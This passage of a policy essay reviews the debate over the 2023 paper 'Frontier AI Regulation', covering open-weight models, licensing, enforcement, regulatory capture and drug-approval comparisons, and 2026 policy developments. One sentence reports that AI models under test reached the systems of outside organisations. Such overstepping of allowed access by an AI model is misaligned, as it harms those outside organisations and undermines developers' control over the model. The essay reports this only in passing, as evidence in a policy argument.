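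A model with a known dangerous capability could easily never qualify for open release. Howard pointed out that an open project could not offer the same assurances as an approved company, even if it trained its model in exactly the same way, because anyone could fine-tune the result for another purpose. A closed developer can meet the paper's standard by adding safeguards to its service, but an open developer has to wait for the rest of society to build defences. "Frontier AI Regulation" did not say how anyone would demonstrate that these defences were good enough.

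The two sides also used different comparisons. Howard disliked the paper's use of "proliferation", a word people associate with nuclear weapons. When people copy software, they call it installing or sharing, and he noted that most websites run on open-source programs, which many people once considered a crazy idea. His comparison suits the benefits of open models better than the risks. Maintainers can fix a flaw in a web server for everyone who installs the update, but a dangerous ability in a published model stays in every copy whose owner wants to keep it.

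### Can a model do harm before anyone uses it?

Howard wanted the law to regulate how people use models rather than how they develop them. He argued that a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, so it cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. He therefore concluded that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He qualified this slightly in a footnote, saying that developers should still consider ethics and impact but need not ensure safety at that stage.

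The conclusion is true only if development involves no use. But developers use their models constantly before release, in tests and in their own work, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of outside organisations. Howard could save the principle by replying that testing counts as use. A law on use would then have to cover how a company tests an unreleased model, which is much of what a development licence was for.

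Howard's criticism was also misdirected. The passage by Anderljung and colleagues that he called a non-sequitur said that regulation might fail if it did not require sufficient testing before *deployment*. Howard defined usage as putting a model to work in a system. Requiring tests before customers do that is a condition on usage, so the passage does not conflict with his principle.

Howard supported the EU's plan to regulate high-risk applications and wanted people to be liable for harm they caused with a model. He also wanted anyone who connected an automated AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it, and some of these connections to require safety checks and audits in advance. He suggested that developers could also be required to publish how they built their models and datasets, much as food companies print nutrition labels.

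During the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* illustrated this position with an analogy that its author admitted was too glib. In the analogy, someone has just invented the hammer. The government could license every buyer, or it could let anyone have one, outlaw assault and pay for police. The second policy works well because most people use hammers to build things, an attack hurts few people at a time, and the police can usually find the attacker. Anderljung and colleagues were worried about criminals and hostile governments, whom courts may never reach, and about harms so large that punishment afterwards would be little use.

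Howard had a better answer to that than liability. He argued that if AI can find a weak point in society's defences, defenders can use AI to find and secure it too. He gave the example of a benchtop DNA printer that could make a dangerous pathogen. He conceded that securing every such machine would be a big job, but said it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. "Frontier AI Regulation" contains little to counter this argument. Anderljung and colleagues welcomed efforts to harden society but said they would not discuss them. They dismissed sector-specific rules as likely to leave some severe risks uncovered, without listing those risks.

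Repairing a weakness can take much longer than finding it, though. Three years later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. He considered this likely enough to test for, but not certain. If he is right about biology, defenders need a head start for Howard's plan to work, and open release doesn't give them one because both sides get the model on the same day.

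### Would enforcement mean watching every computer?

Howard thought that a rule on AI development would have to cover more than data centres, because people around the world can train a model together by connecting their computers over the internet. Volunteers had already lent their computers to scientific projects such as Folding@home, and Howard claimed that gamers owned more computing capacity than the AI industry was using. He concluded that a government that wanted full compliance would have to monitor personal computers too. He quoted Shavit, who had written in a separate paper that policing citizens' computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard added that only global surveillance and the bombing of data centres could deliver the compliance that the 2023 paper proposed.

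This is Howard's largest exaggeration. "Frontier AI Regulation" discussed powers to investigate companies. It proposed no monitoring of chips or personal computers, which Howard acknowledged in a footnote. In another footnote, he limited his remark about surveillance and bombing to the case where AI is powerful enough to justify such regulation. Neither qualification appears in the main text, where most readers would have needed it.

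A rough calculation supports his point that the computing power exists. Suppose that a gaming computer manages a tenth of an Nvidia A100 chip's top speed, or 1.9 × 10^19 operations a week, and that a million owners leave theirs running day and night. Together they would perform 1.9 × 10^25 operations a week and reach 10^26 in a little over five weeks. In practice it would take much longer, because the machines would have to exchange huge amounts of data over home internet connections. The organisers also couldn't recruit a million gamers in secret, so a regulator could find them without watching the gamers.

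Anderljung and colleagues had roughly Howard's policy in mind as a fallback if training became cheap enough for millions of people. The two sides disagreed about whether the conditions for that policy already existed.

### Who would control the controllers?

Howard's main complaint was about power, the subject on which the paper is weakest. He said "Frontier AI Regulation" failed to address the gap between people who have a full model and people who have only a service, though he admitted he hadn't seen anyone else address it either. He expected a licensing board to become possibly the most powerful group in the world, since it would decide who could build the most powerful technology. He also cited the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had warned that if a handful of companies made all the advanced models, a single flaw could spread to everything built on them.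 Those companies would also influence people's opinions and decide which speech was acceptable.

In the paper, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licences could centralise power in the companies that held them, and wrote that governments should actively stop regulation from strengthening incumbents. They suggested two remedies: powers to prevent abuses of market dominance, and public support for widespread access to low-risk, high-benefit AI systems.

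Neither remedy would close the gap that Howard described. Competition law can stop a dominant company from overcharging or shutting out rivals, but a company can keep its best model to itself without doing either. Wider access to low-risk systems helps people who need those systems, but the power comes from the high-risk ones, which would stay with the companies. It would have helped if "Frontier AI Regulation" had said who outside the companies should have access to the strongest models, and on what terms. The outside testers it called for would have access only for a limited time and purpose.

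"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that government regulation had "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests and by corrupt or authoritarian regimes. It raised, but did not answer, the questions of where the regulatory authority should sit, what checks it would need, and the minimum powers it would need. Readers who already trusted their government could accept leaving these questions for later. Howard questioned whether anyone should create the authority at all, so the paper gave him no reason to change his mind.

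His alternative also had a gap, because publishing a model's weights does not give people the computers to run it. Anderljung and colleagues noted that frontier models seldom ran on consumer hardware and usually needed rented chips. An open frontier model would therefore help a university or a medium-sized company much more than a private citizen, and the biggest owners of data centres could still run the most copies.

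### What did the authors reply?

GovAI brought both sides together in the summer of 2023 for a webinar, *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* O'Keefe and Anderljung summarised the paper. Howard responded, as did Irene Solaiman, policy director of Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open models. "Frontier AI Regulation" had cited Solaiman's research on ways of releasing models and thanked her for feedback.

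O'Keefe later recounted the exchange with Howard in an online discussion. He and Anderljung had asked Howard whether he would still want to publish an AI system if it turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote. Howard answered that AI is not like an atom bomb. O'Keefe thought this was a legitimate opinion but didn't answer the question, because Howard hadn't said what the right policy would be if he was wrong. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to Howard's essay. There he asks what would happen if everyone had the full power of AI and replies mainly that most people are good, which isn't enough if one person could use the technology to kill many.

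O'Keefe also insisted that the paper had acknowledged each of Howard's major points, and he disliked the language about "elite panic" and the enemies of the Enlightenment. He said people in his field had long worried about concentration of power, which was the subject of his own first major publication in it. The commenter he was debating replied that Howard saw concentrated power as the whole issue, so a mention near the end of the paper would never have satisfied him. After returning to the recording, the commenter had much more sympathy for Howard than in 2023.

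O'Keefe then conceded that the paper should have said more about centralisation. He thought Howard's essay had on the whole improved the debate, and said he often cited it. He shared the presumption in favour of open source, but believed that it had exceptions and that there was still a good case for some licensing despite the worry about centralised power. He thought Howard found licensing morally outrageous and would have objected even if the paper had been more politely worded.

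He defended the paper as an example of researchers stating their full case instead of opening with a compromise. That is hard to reconcile with Bullock and Anderljung's explanation in 2023 that the group had left out ambitious proposals so that its members would stay together. The hedging lost the paper support among people who wanted stronger rules, and it evidently did not reassure Howard.

### How much danger does openness add?

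In 2024 a large group of researchers tried to put the argument about open models on a firmer footing. Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers whom Howard had cited, led it together with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who had commented on the 2023 paper. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, they argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, measured against existing technology. They set out what an analyst should do to estimate it:

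- identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how
- estimate the risk that exists without open models
- describe the defences that already exist
- produce evidence of what open models add
- consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues compared this list with earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that the research was not enough to establish the marginal risk. They thought many disagreements came from researchers covering different items on the list and making different assumptions.

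Anderljung and colleagues proposed much the same test for dangerous capabilities in 2023, in less detail. So open-source advocates and supporters of licensing could in principle have settled many cases with the same experiment. The inconclusive laboratory trial of 2025 was close to such an experiment, because its participants used models without the filters that block dangerous requests, and people who download open models can also run them without such filters.

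In practice, the two positions differ when evidence is missing. Advocates of openness see a shortage of evidence as a reason to leave a model alone, while the 2023 scheme puts a model with uncertain risks in a tier with monitoring and limits on its weights. The definition of marginal risk doesn't determine which default to use. Choosing one requires judging whether a mistaken release would be worse than a mistaken restriction, which depends on how bad the worst case is.

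The choice of baseline also matters. If each new open model raises the risk of some attack by 10 percent over the models already public, and a regulator considers 10 percent acceptable, every release passes. After ten releases, the risk is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10). A regulator can avoid this by fixing the baseline at an earlier date, but would then blame new models for dangers that older ones had already created.

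### Where do open weights stand in 2026?

Open-source advocates have since gained powerful allies. In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed nearly as well as the best American ones. This prompted a wave of support for open models, described in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), 235 companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. The signatories include Hugging Face, Mozilla and the open research group EleutherAI, as well as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Cohere, the four companies whose employees had helped write the 2023 paper.

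Much of the letter resembles Howard's essay. The signatories argue that a few closed models create single points of failure, that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that more people looking at a model will find more of its flaws. They also concede that the original developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse, which Howard had passed over quickly. They oppose "premature restrictions" without saying when a restriction would stop being premature, so a company could sign and still support rules for the most dangerous models. Many signatories also have money at stake. Cloud companies, for example, can earn from hosting open models that others paid to train.

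Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", the phrase the 2023 paper had used. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, exempting start-ups and academics whose models were less capable. He did not accept that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers, and thought testing should settle both questions. Anthropic's position was the closest to the paper's of those taken that summer, although no Anthropic employee had co-authored the paper.

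Howard has not moved closer to the companies' position. In June 2026, in a thread quoted by Willison, he proposed that the laboratory with the best model should give everyone else access while agreeing not to use it for its own frontier research. He meant this for people who wanted to slow the use of AI to improve AI, but he preferred to open that work up to as many people as possible. In 2023 he had argued that there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1 percent. In July 2026, as Willison reports, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, who evidently did not think they had decades, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

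The US government now favors openness, at least for American models. Under guidelines that officials discussed with companies in August 2026, developers of the most capable closed models would voluntarily submit them for government testing before release. Open-weight models from American companies would be exempt, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This reverses the priority in the 2023 proposal, in which Anderljung and colleagues urged the most caution for models that nobody could withdraw after release. The exemption may matter little while the strongest American models are closed, but it would matter more if an American company released one of them as an open-weight model.

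In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the same idea in legislation. He argued that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it also lets anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides. His argument holds if open models can become capable enough to cause a catastrophe. An advocate who denies that, or who believes that defences will keep pace, can consistently want a bill that does both.

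Washington's objections to Chinese open models are mostly about dependence. On the routing service OpenRouter, 60 percent of American requests in August 2026, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure comes from a congressional report published in November and cited in Uren (2026), *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. The report also found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token, and it recommended that the United States develop open models of its own. Uren found the report vague about the specific security risks of Chinese models. Officials have considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models but have not restricted it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

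Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests letting AI companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The 2023 proposals also required developers to show that a release was safe enough, but did not require them to release the models that passed. Adding that requirement would partly answer Howard's complaint that the companies would keep everything.

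In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models by nationality. Anthropic could not enforce this across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, The Next Web reported. The company called the order disproportionate and said that other models had the same capability. Both sides of the debate could cite the outcome. The government had successfully used the kind of emergency withdrawal power that "Frontier AI Regulation" had called for. But customers in every country lost the models because of one government's decision, which was the kind of dependence Howard had warned about.

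## What did academics and legal scholars object to?

Howard feared that a licensing authority would be too powerful. Most of the academics and lawyers who wrote about licences doubted that such an authority could do its job, and few of them were replying to Anderljung and colleagues. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton researchers whom Howard had cited, made their case in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, on 10 June 2023, almost four weeks before "Frontier AI Regulation" appeared. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) name Microsoft and OpenAI's Sam Altman as their examples of those calling for licences. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite "Frontier AI Regulation", but they question any regime modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale. Koonin (2026),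 in *Regulating AI Development*, attacks an emerging "regulatory consensus" without naming "Frontier AI Regulation".

Their objections are still relevant to "Frontier AI Regulation" because it considered the same tools. The paper had already conceded several of these points, so part of the dispute is whether its concessions went far enough.

### Could a government enforce a licence?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan first argued that a government would have to find developers who never applied for a licence, probably by making data centres report customers who used a lot of computing power. They argued that this surveillance would have to become more intrusive and cover more countries as training got cheaper. They noted that the cost of training an image classifier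 to a fixed standard had fallen by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

Kapoor and Narayanan's other example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models. Its developers had trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimated cost less than $1 million. At the Amazon prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, those 553,000 or so chip-hours would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate holds only near the lower price, though bulk customers usually pay less. Plenty of organisations could afford even the higher figure. But Falcon is a poor example of the models that "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed licensing. Even at full speed, those chips would have performed only about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26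 that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested as a possible threshold.

Kapoor and Narayanan considered licensing only the most powerful models. They thought this might be more feasible, but that enforcing it would require extraordinary powers unless every capable developer cooperated, and that it would gain a few years at most. Anderljung and colleagues could accept much of this, since their own fallback, if training became cheap, was to regulate use and build defences. A few years might be enough to prepare those defences if governments used the time.

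By May 2026 the two critics had shortened their estimate of how long controls on who has a capability can delay its spread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that the delay would be a few months, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They think maintaining even that delay would push governments towards licensing every release and restricting open weights.

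They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens toolmakers rather than those who misuse the tools, and bypasses the normal process of government. A licensing requirement enacted by a legislature would have the first two features but not the third. They also think such a measure needs more justification where a less restrictive alternative exists. The 2023 paper set a similar condition, reserving licences for cases where other approaches looked inadequate. So the two sides largely agree on the test but disagree about how good the alternatives are.

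Kapoor and Narayanan instead prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. Their best evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no person could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The US government also once tried to restrict encryption software, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

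Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience has weaknesses as a plan. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids still have poor defences. Resilience also requires far more people to act than licensing does, and they doubt that the US federal government is good at organising them. A supporter of licensing could fairly reply that a few months' delay is most valuable to those poorly defended hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they think testing before release could help if it gave defenders time to prepare.

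Their 2023 post also warned of monoculture, in which many services depend on the same few models. Besides shared security flaws, they feared outcomes such as a person being turned down by every employer because all of them screened applicants with the same model. Licences might make this worse by reducing the number of developers. But Kapoor and Narayanan noted that thousands of applications already relied on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and no government had required a licence for that. Monoculture is therefore a reason to want competition policy whether or not licences exist.

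### Would a regulator have the staff and the tests?

Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, argue that regulation can go wrong in a similar way to a misaligned AI system, which pursues something other than what people wanted. A rule may fail to reduce the harm lawmakers had in mind, or it may serve one public value but undermine another. For example, stricter privacy rules can make it harder to check whether a system treats racial groups differently, because the check requires knowing people's race.

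Guha and colleagues' main example of a mismatch between a rule and the harm it is meant to prevent is biological weapons. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, in an hour, chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students with no scientific training and explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. If the chatbots added so little, licensing language models would hardly reduce the danger, and governments might do better to control laboratories and raw materials. Anderljung and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection with their own test of marginal risk, and the Wikipedia comparison is a good reason to take that test seriously. However, the comparison covers only chatbots from 2023, so it cannot show what later models add.

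Guha and colleagues then examine four tools. For each, they ask whether the necessary technical methods exist, whether the government could administer it, and what would be lost by adopting it.

On **disclosure**, they warn that a rule may demand information nobody can collect, and that an agency needs expertise to know what to ask for and to check the answers. Starting with voluntary disclosure, as the 2023 paper suggested, would give developers time to find out which questions they can answer, but the agency would still need officials who can evaluate the answers.

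Registration could also be difficult, although it sounds easier because an agency only has to keep a list. The criteria for inclusion may not reflect risk, the number of entries could be large, developers might evade the requirement, and several agencies would have to coordinate. Anderljung and colleagues had not worked out registration in enough detail to address these problems.

Licensing is difficult because the standards have to make sense whatever people use the model for. A drug regulator judges a medicine for a particular disease, whereas the same language model can write advertisements and answer medical questions. The paper's focus on severe risks to public safety helps because officials don't have to judge every use. They still need a reliable test for each severe risk, which nobody had in 2023.

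**Auditing** is effective but expensive, according to Guha and colleagues, and no US agency was well placed or funded to do it. A government that relied on private auditors would have to trust their independence, which is notoriously hard to ensure. The list of what outside testers need in "Frontier AI Regulation" does not say who would choose and pay them, and a developer that can dismiss its auditor has a way to influence the result.

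*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief based on the article, estimates that creating a licensing agency and its criteria would take months, if not years. Anderljung and colleagues knew that governments lacked expertise. They praised TechCongress, which places technologists as advisers in the US Congress, but thought it unlikely to be enough. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, which gives an idea of the possible scale of supervision. An AI regulator overseeing a handful of developers would need far fewer staff, but it would have to recruit people those developers also want to hire.

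Experienced agencies also fall behind on following up after approval. The FDA often tells companies to carry out further studies when it approves their drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on the drugs approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had completed 26 of the 85 studies they had promised and submitted another eight for review. An AI developer's promise to keep testing a model after release would need closer supervision than the FDA gave those studies.

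Anderljung and colleagues warned against regulating too early. Premature rules might entrench poor methods, or burden the research on reliability and safety that any regulator would depend on. But they concluded that action should begin immediately despite uncertainty about the best approach. The two positions are compatible if the first steps are to hire experts and develop tests, which is roughly the order they recommended. Guha and colleagues also want modest first steps, such as a system for reporting harmful incidents and official oversight of private auditors. They advise against a new "superagency" for AI.

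### Is a model enough like a medicine?

The 2023 paper compared a deployment licence to drug approval in a single sentence. Ezell and Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the comparison in much more depth. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step.

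The testing and the veto strengthen each other. Companies follow the agency's methods because they need its permission, and they test more because the agency is harder to satisfy than their own managers. Drug companies also make most of their money from new products, so even rich ones want to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge their next application. Frontier developers would probably have the same incentive, since they release new models often and depend on them for revenue.

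Other parts of the system transfer less easily. The table sets out the conditions that Carpenter and Ezell think approval relies on.

| What approval needs | Medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A product that officials can identify | The law defines what counts as a new drug | Further training or added software can change a model's risks, so it is unclear when a new one begins |
| Companies that officials can find | Costs and patents make drug developers visible | The leading developers are known, but cheaper methods could add many small ones |
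| Tests for known risks | Decades of data on damage to the liver and heart | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Tests that officials can observe | Companies register drugs before human trials, and outside experts help to run them | Developers share limited information and document their testing unevenly |
| A way to detect unapproved products | Insurers, doctors and drug enforcement agencies | Computing providers may notice large training runs, but other countries may not cooperate |

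Carpenter and Ezell consider the third condition perhaps the most important. Drug trials work because officials know most of what can go wrong and can count how often it does. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers liver failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of people). This assumes that later patients resemble those in the trial.

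If a developer sends a million prompts to a model and gets no dangerous help, the same calculation puts the failure rate below about three in a million, but only for prompts like those tested. An attacker will look for untested prompts and may need only one to work. A larger test would lower that limit but wouldn't solve this problem.

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that with frontier AI, people may not even be able to complete the list. They point out that regulators' stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers who try to make a model misbehave can make the same mistake, because they too start from dangers somebody has already imagined.

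AI developers already imitate medicine's use of stand-in measures. Officials often approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, for example, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Researchers can check how well tumour shrinkage predicts survival, since they eventually learn how long patients lived. Dangerous-capability evaluations also stand in for real-world harm, but nobody has observed the catastrophes they are meant to predict. A regulator would have to decide how much a worrying score matters with very little evidence linking scores to outcomes.

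The comparison with medicines supports the 2023 paper on one point. A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to harm anyone if it stays off the market, but a thief can take and use a model that its developer decided not to release. Carpenter and Ezell say this raises the question of whether approval should start before deployment, perhaps with large training runs. The development licence in "Frontier AI Regulation" addressed the same problem.

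They do not think the obstacles are permanent. When US drug law began in 1906, the government could inspect products and remove them from the market, but it could not block most medicines before sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required proof that a drug was effective. Each stage relied on advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulators might likewise begin with reporting rules and learn from them how to run an approval system. Anderljung and colleagues similarly suggested starting with standards and visibility, with licences later, if at all.

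Drug regulation took decades to reach its current form, and crises prompted some of the changes. Carpenter and Ezell admit that learning by experience has a drawback here, because a society may struggle to recover from the worst AI accidents. The history is therefore a good guide to how to build a regulator, but it gives less reason to think there is time to build one.

### Whose interests would the regulator serve?

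In the AI as Normal Technology post, Kapoor and Narayanan described the companies' lobbying for licences as a form of regulatory capture, which they thought could begin before a regulator existed. They expected that if the lobbying succeeded, the companies would dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. Guha and colleagues made the milder point that a rule can serve a legitimate public purpose and still protect powerful incumbents from competition.

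Anderljung and colleagues had warned of both dangers, but most of their remedies, such as staff rotation and waiting periods for former officials, were for an agency that already existed. These measures do little about the earlier choice of which regulatory tool to use. For that choice, "Frontier AI Regulation" offered only its general advice to consult academics and civil society first.

Their remedies for capture also conflict, because some would worsen the lack of expertise that the paper treated as a cause of capture. The agency needs people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the developers. A long waiting period before officials can return to industry would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also discourage specialists from joining. Rotating officials to a new post every two years, for example, would give them less time to learn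 how one company works.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may be feasible partly because an industry has few companies. Officials can supervise a handful of large developers with lawyers and compliance departments much more easily than hundreds of start-ups. If that is right, a licensing regime would work best in the concentrated market that its critics fear, and a government that brought in many new competitors would make supervision harder. The subsidies that Anderljung and colleagues proposed for small developers would help with the cost of compliance but would not reduce the number of companies to supervise.

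(Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder, also supported the work of Carpenter and Ezell, who thank Anderljung for discussions. In this case at least, its money paid for a sceptical assessment of a policy that many people in its network favoured.)

### Would companies and countries escape the rules?

Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders but thinks they have far less control over who develops it. Supervisors have power over banks because a bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisor could, he argues, move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its models. Developers already based abroad would not be subject to that supervisor.

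Anderljung and colleagues had already discussed the risk that developers would move abroad to avoid regulation, which they called regulatory flight. They suggested that a country apply its rules to any model people there can use, wherever the developer is based. A developer could then avoid the rules only by leaving that market, and few companies would give up a large one. Firms sometimes follow Californian or European rules worldwide because they want to keep selling in those markets. Scholars call this the California effect and the Brussels effect.

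Restricting market access is a good answer to a company that wants to sell to the public. It doesn't help with a foreign army, or with a company that keeps its best model for internal use, because neither needs the market. A development licence was supposed to cover internal use, but it is also the kind of rule that is easiest to escape by moving. The remedy therefore works better for the deployment licence, which "Frontier AI Regulation" would have introduced first, than for the development licence, which it treated as a complement.

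Koonin argues that an international agreement would not fill the gap. Inspectors can look for uranium enrichment plants, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Countries also have strong military and economic reasons to cheat, and he compares the likely result to the record of climate agreements. His claim that a bedroom can serve as the laboratory may be true of small models, but it goes too far, because a training run of 10^26 operations takes thousands of chips. Carpenter and Ezell think the companies renting out that much computing power might notice such a run, although they agree that regulators would need common minimum rules and cooperation across borders.

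Countries do not always compete to have the weakest rules. European governments long had less demanding standards for medicines than the United States, but Europe then became stricter. According to Carpenter and Ezell, many observers now consider its system the tougher of the two. Medicines offer less military advantage than AI, though, so Koonin could reasonably expect governments to behave worse with AI.

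He still wants domestic regulation. American developers would have to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, test results and incidents, and show them in confidence to a designated government body. He also sees merit in continuous supervision, with the power to require improvements before a problem becomes a public crisis. That resembles the regulatory visibility in the 2023 paper, with some enforcement added. He rejects prior approval and the belief that domestic rules can control development worldwide, and he warns that badly designed record-keeping could turn into "compliance theater".

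### What might governments do instead?

Some critics thought licences went too far, but Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that licensing alone is not enough, especially if it applies only to models above a certain level of capability. Its target was the licensing proposal that Altman had made to the US Senate in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues had described frontier regulation as one part of a broader set of policies and said that the risks of existing systems also needed urgent attention.

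Others tried to design a workable approval system. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 report, sets out a regime in which the largest AI projects need approval before training and again before deployment. These two approvals correspond closely to the two licences in the 2023 paper. Supporters of licensing needed such a design because critics could otherwise keep attacking a metaphor rather than a concrete proposal. But the design does not provide the missing tests, and officials at each stage would still have to decide what counts as safe enough.

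In *From Principles to Rules*, also from 2024, Schuett, Anderljung and several colleagues asked when a law should state a broad principle, such as that developers must keep their models safe, and when it should prescribe a particular test. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies a clearer idea of what to do, but they go out of date sooner than principles. They recommended starting with principles under close supervision and making the requirements more specific as knowledge improved.

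That is a sensible response to the fear of writing immature methods into law, but it makes the shortage of staff more serious. An official enforcing a rule can often check whether the company ran the required test, while one enforcing a principle has to judge whether the company's whole approach is adequate. A weak agency with a broad principle might accept whatever the developer proposed, and regulatory capture could begin that way.

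Gillian Hadfield, one of the paper's 24 authors, took up its least developed idea within days of publication. In July 2023, she, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. A government would then know which models exist without having to approve them. Cuéllar later co-wrote the article by Guha and colleagues, which lists the weaknesses of registration, so he evidently saw problems with the idea. A registry would at least have given officials practice in defining which models they cared about, and a later licensing system would need the same definition.

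In 2025, Dean Ball, who with Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers by their spending, suggested that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. The private bodies could hire specialists at market salaries and change their standards quickly, which would relieve the government of some of this work. But if developers could choose among certifiers, they might favour the most lenient one, so the government would still need enough expertise to notice when a certifier had become too generous.

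Ball later supported mandatory safety audits of frontier models. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), he called for them in a May 2026 New York Times article with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI. Ball had by then worked in the Trump White House. An audit requirement is not a licensing requirement if a company can release its model regardless of the audit's result, though a law could easily attach consequences to a bad one.

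### Which objections apply only to licences?

The objections that depend on a government's power to refuse permission apply mainly to licences. Under a reporting rule, the government does not decide who may enter the market, so the rule protects incumbents much less, and officials who misuse it cannot keep a rival's product off sale. The comparison with medicines also matters less for reporting, because a company can report its test results before anyone has agreed on a pass mark. Kapoor and Narayanan's fear that controls would escalate towards approval of every release matters less as well.

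Stanford HAI notes that many of the concerns about licensing also apply to registration, disclosure and auditing. A developer who hides a training run from a licensing authority will also leave it off a register. Foreign companies that do no business in a country can ignore both its licensing and its reporting rules. Any compulsory scheme needs a definition of the models it covers and staff who can understand the information companies send.

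Voluntary standards do little damage if they turn out to be wrong, because developers can abandon them. Once a law makes them compulsory, a poor test can burden every developer and give the public false confidence, even if the law requires no licence. Industry can also influence a standard while experts are still writing it, long before an agency enforces it. The critics' arguments about immature tests and regulatory capture therefore apply to compulsory standards almost as strongly as to licences.

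Reporting fared best with the critics, most of whom want some form of it. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency and auditing among the measures that people on both sides support, Koonin would make developers keep records for the government, and Guha and colleagues favour reports of harmful incidents. A legislature that rejected licences on these critics' advice could still adopt much of what Anderljung and colleagues proposed under "regulatory visibility".

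## What traces did the paper leave in the policy documents of 2023 and 2024?

In their conclusion, Anderljung and colleagues named the United States and the United Kingdom as natural leaders in carrying out their proposals. Less than four months later, President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report to the government, and Britain hosted an international summit on "frontier AI". The timing alone does not show that the paper led to either, because many people were making similar proposals in 2023 and both governments had begun work on AI before the paper came out.

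A citation would be the best evidence that the people who drafted a document had used the paper. Reused wording comes next, provided the phrase is unusual and the drafters could not easily have found it elsewhere. If one of the paper's 24 authors helped with a document, the paper's ideas had a way in, but that author may have contributed something else entirely. The weakest evidence is a resemblance in a document that came out soon afterwards. (A missing citation proves little. Executive orders generally cite statutes and earlier orders, and company announcements seldom cite anything.)

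### Which of the ideas were already in circulation?

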